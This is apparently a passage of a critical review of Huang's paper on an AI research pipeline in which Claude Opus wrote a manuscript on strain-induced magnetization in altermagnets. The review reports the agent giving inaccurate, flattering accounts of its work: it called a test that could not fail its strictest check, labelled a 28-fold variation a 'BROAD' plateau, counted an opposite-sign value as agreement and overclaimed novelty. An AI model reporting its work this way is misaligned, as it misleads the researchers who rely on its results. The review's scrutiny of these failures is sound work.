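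Huang presents the switch from a single stretch to a shear as an example of a fresh session catching an earlier mistake. The shear was a reasonable choice, but the manuscript's reason for rejecting the single stretch is wrong. One of the agent's checks on CsV₂Te₂O has a related flaw. The agent enforced the full symmetry of the unstrained crystal, got zeros to 14 decimal places, and called this its strictest test, but the program would return those zeros whether or not the rest of the calculation was right.

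Finally, the agent calls its result the first realization in a real material of an effect predicted in *Topological piezomagnetic effect in two-dimensional Dirac quadrupole altermagnets* (Radhakrishnan, Bell and colleagues, 2026). That prediction is for two-dimensional insulators, while CsV₂Te₂O is a three-dimensional metal. The agent's value is also 19 times what it expected from the simple model, and it offers three explanations for the difference but tests none. In addition, the agent's formula gives an energy of 0.668 electronvolts, which the manuscript reports as a magnetic moment of 0.668 μB without any conversion, so the factor of 19 means little until someone supplies one.

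### The comparison runs

Huang also ran the pipeline on the same topic without the reproduction stage. The agent started with the notes and rules from the end of the main pilot, including the three additions. It found the published value of 0.176 and saved it in its files. It then calculated 0.066 but never compared the two, even in four rounds of review. In the last round it varied the energy window, and the magnetization fell from 0.140 to 0.005, a factor of 28. The agent described this as a "BROAD" plateau. It assumed without testing that the error would cancel in the strain coefficients, and kept its conclusions.

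The agent had the right information and didn't use it. Huang concludes that the pipeline works because it forces the agent to compare its results with published values. That is plausible, but removing the reproduction stage also removed many sessions of work on the settings. A cleaner test would skip the reproductions but still require the agent to write its value next to the published one. Since 0.176 is itself in doubt, being closer to it does not make a result more correct. The agent's clearer failure was ignoring a 28-fold change.

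The agent did use the published paper for one comparison, the ratio of orbital to spin magnetization, which is about 88. Huang calls this ratio meaningless, arguing that symmetry makes the spin part exactly zero. That conflicts with the reference paper, in which Ye and colleagues found a spin part of 0.002 μB. Dividing the orbital part, 0.176 μB, by this value gives 88. Still, comparing the ratio was no substitute for comparing the magnetizations.

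The baseline, an earlier run, ended without a manuscript. Three planning sessions independently chose the same subject, a sideways flow of heat carried by vibrations in manganese telluride and chromium antimonide. Earlier researchers had tested the theory only on simplified models of other kinds of crystal. The agent wrote about 1,200 lines of code and had no published calculation for the real materials to check it against. Two later review sessions refuted the main result. In the main run, the agent rejected a similar idea because a new rule required that existing software be able to carry out every step of the simulation.

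The rule probably helped, but the baseline also lacked the curated notes and the list of topics already taken, so one comparison cannot show which change made the difference. The baseline is also a failed attempt that informed the later design. Many researchers would have left it out, and including it makes the paper more informative.

### One run and one judge

The main run covers one research direction, and nobody has repeated it. Huang acknowledges both limits and explains that each full run takes about six days. A single success would be weak evidence of reliability, and it is debatable whether this run succeeded.

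Huang also built the system, wrote the prompts, debugged the failed reproductions, classified the interventions and judged the manuscript to be of publication grade. A workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference, accepted the paper about the pipeline, but that was not a review of the physics. The paper includes a warning that the manuscript has had no such review and that its claims may be wrong. No outside assessment of the manuscript appears to have been published by early December 2026, though a specialist in altermagnets could probably find the problem with the magnetic order in an afternoon.

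### Huang's three checks

Huang proposes three checks for deciding whether to believe such results.

**Does the agent compare its claims with published values?** It does in part. The agent tracked seven published values, matched four within the set tolerances and attached caveats to the other three. The tolerances ranged from 0.1% for the spacing of atoms in a crystal to a factor of two for one Hall effect. Only one comparison, for the spin part of the strain response in MnTe, tests the kind of coefficient the manuscript is about. The agent got −0.40, while the published value is +0.76 in the same units. It counted this as agreement within a factor of two and attributed the opposite sign to convention. There was no published calculation of the orbital strain coefficients to compare with.

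Fresh sessions often catch what a single session misses. The paper counts 15 catches during the pilot, seven of them by sessions told to look for faults. But later reviews missed errors in the sign of the energy difference and in the slope, which should be −1.91. They also missed the agent's claim that 0.39 is twenty times smaller than 2.77, when it is about seven times smaller.

**Have other researchers confirmed the published values?** They have not confirmed the value for the orbital magnetization of MnTe. Huang says only one value had been published for this material, and later found it unreliable.

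The case does not pass all three checks, and the checks don't cover the important question of whether the comparisons test the quantity in the headline. A program can give the right magnetization for an unstrained crystal but the wrong change under strain, just as the small-swing equation for a pendulum gives the wrong period for wide swings.

### How to word the claim

The evidence supports a claim like this one:

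In a single six-day run, Claude Opus chose a research topic, matched four of seven published values within set tolerances, ran new calculations and wrote a complete manuscript. It worked from detailed prompts and notes, and a physicist added three rules about method after some reproductions failed. The agent recognized that its magnetization for MnTe had not converged.

The evidence does not support the claim that an agent autonomously produced a publication-grade manuscript with three new physics findings. Nobody outside the project has judged the manuscript fit to publish. Of the three findings, the first mainly confirms a pattern that symmetry requires, the second has no reliable size or sign, and the third probably assumes the wrong magnetic order.
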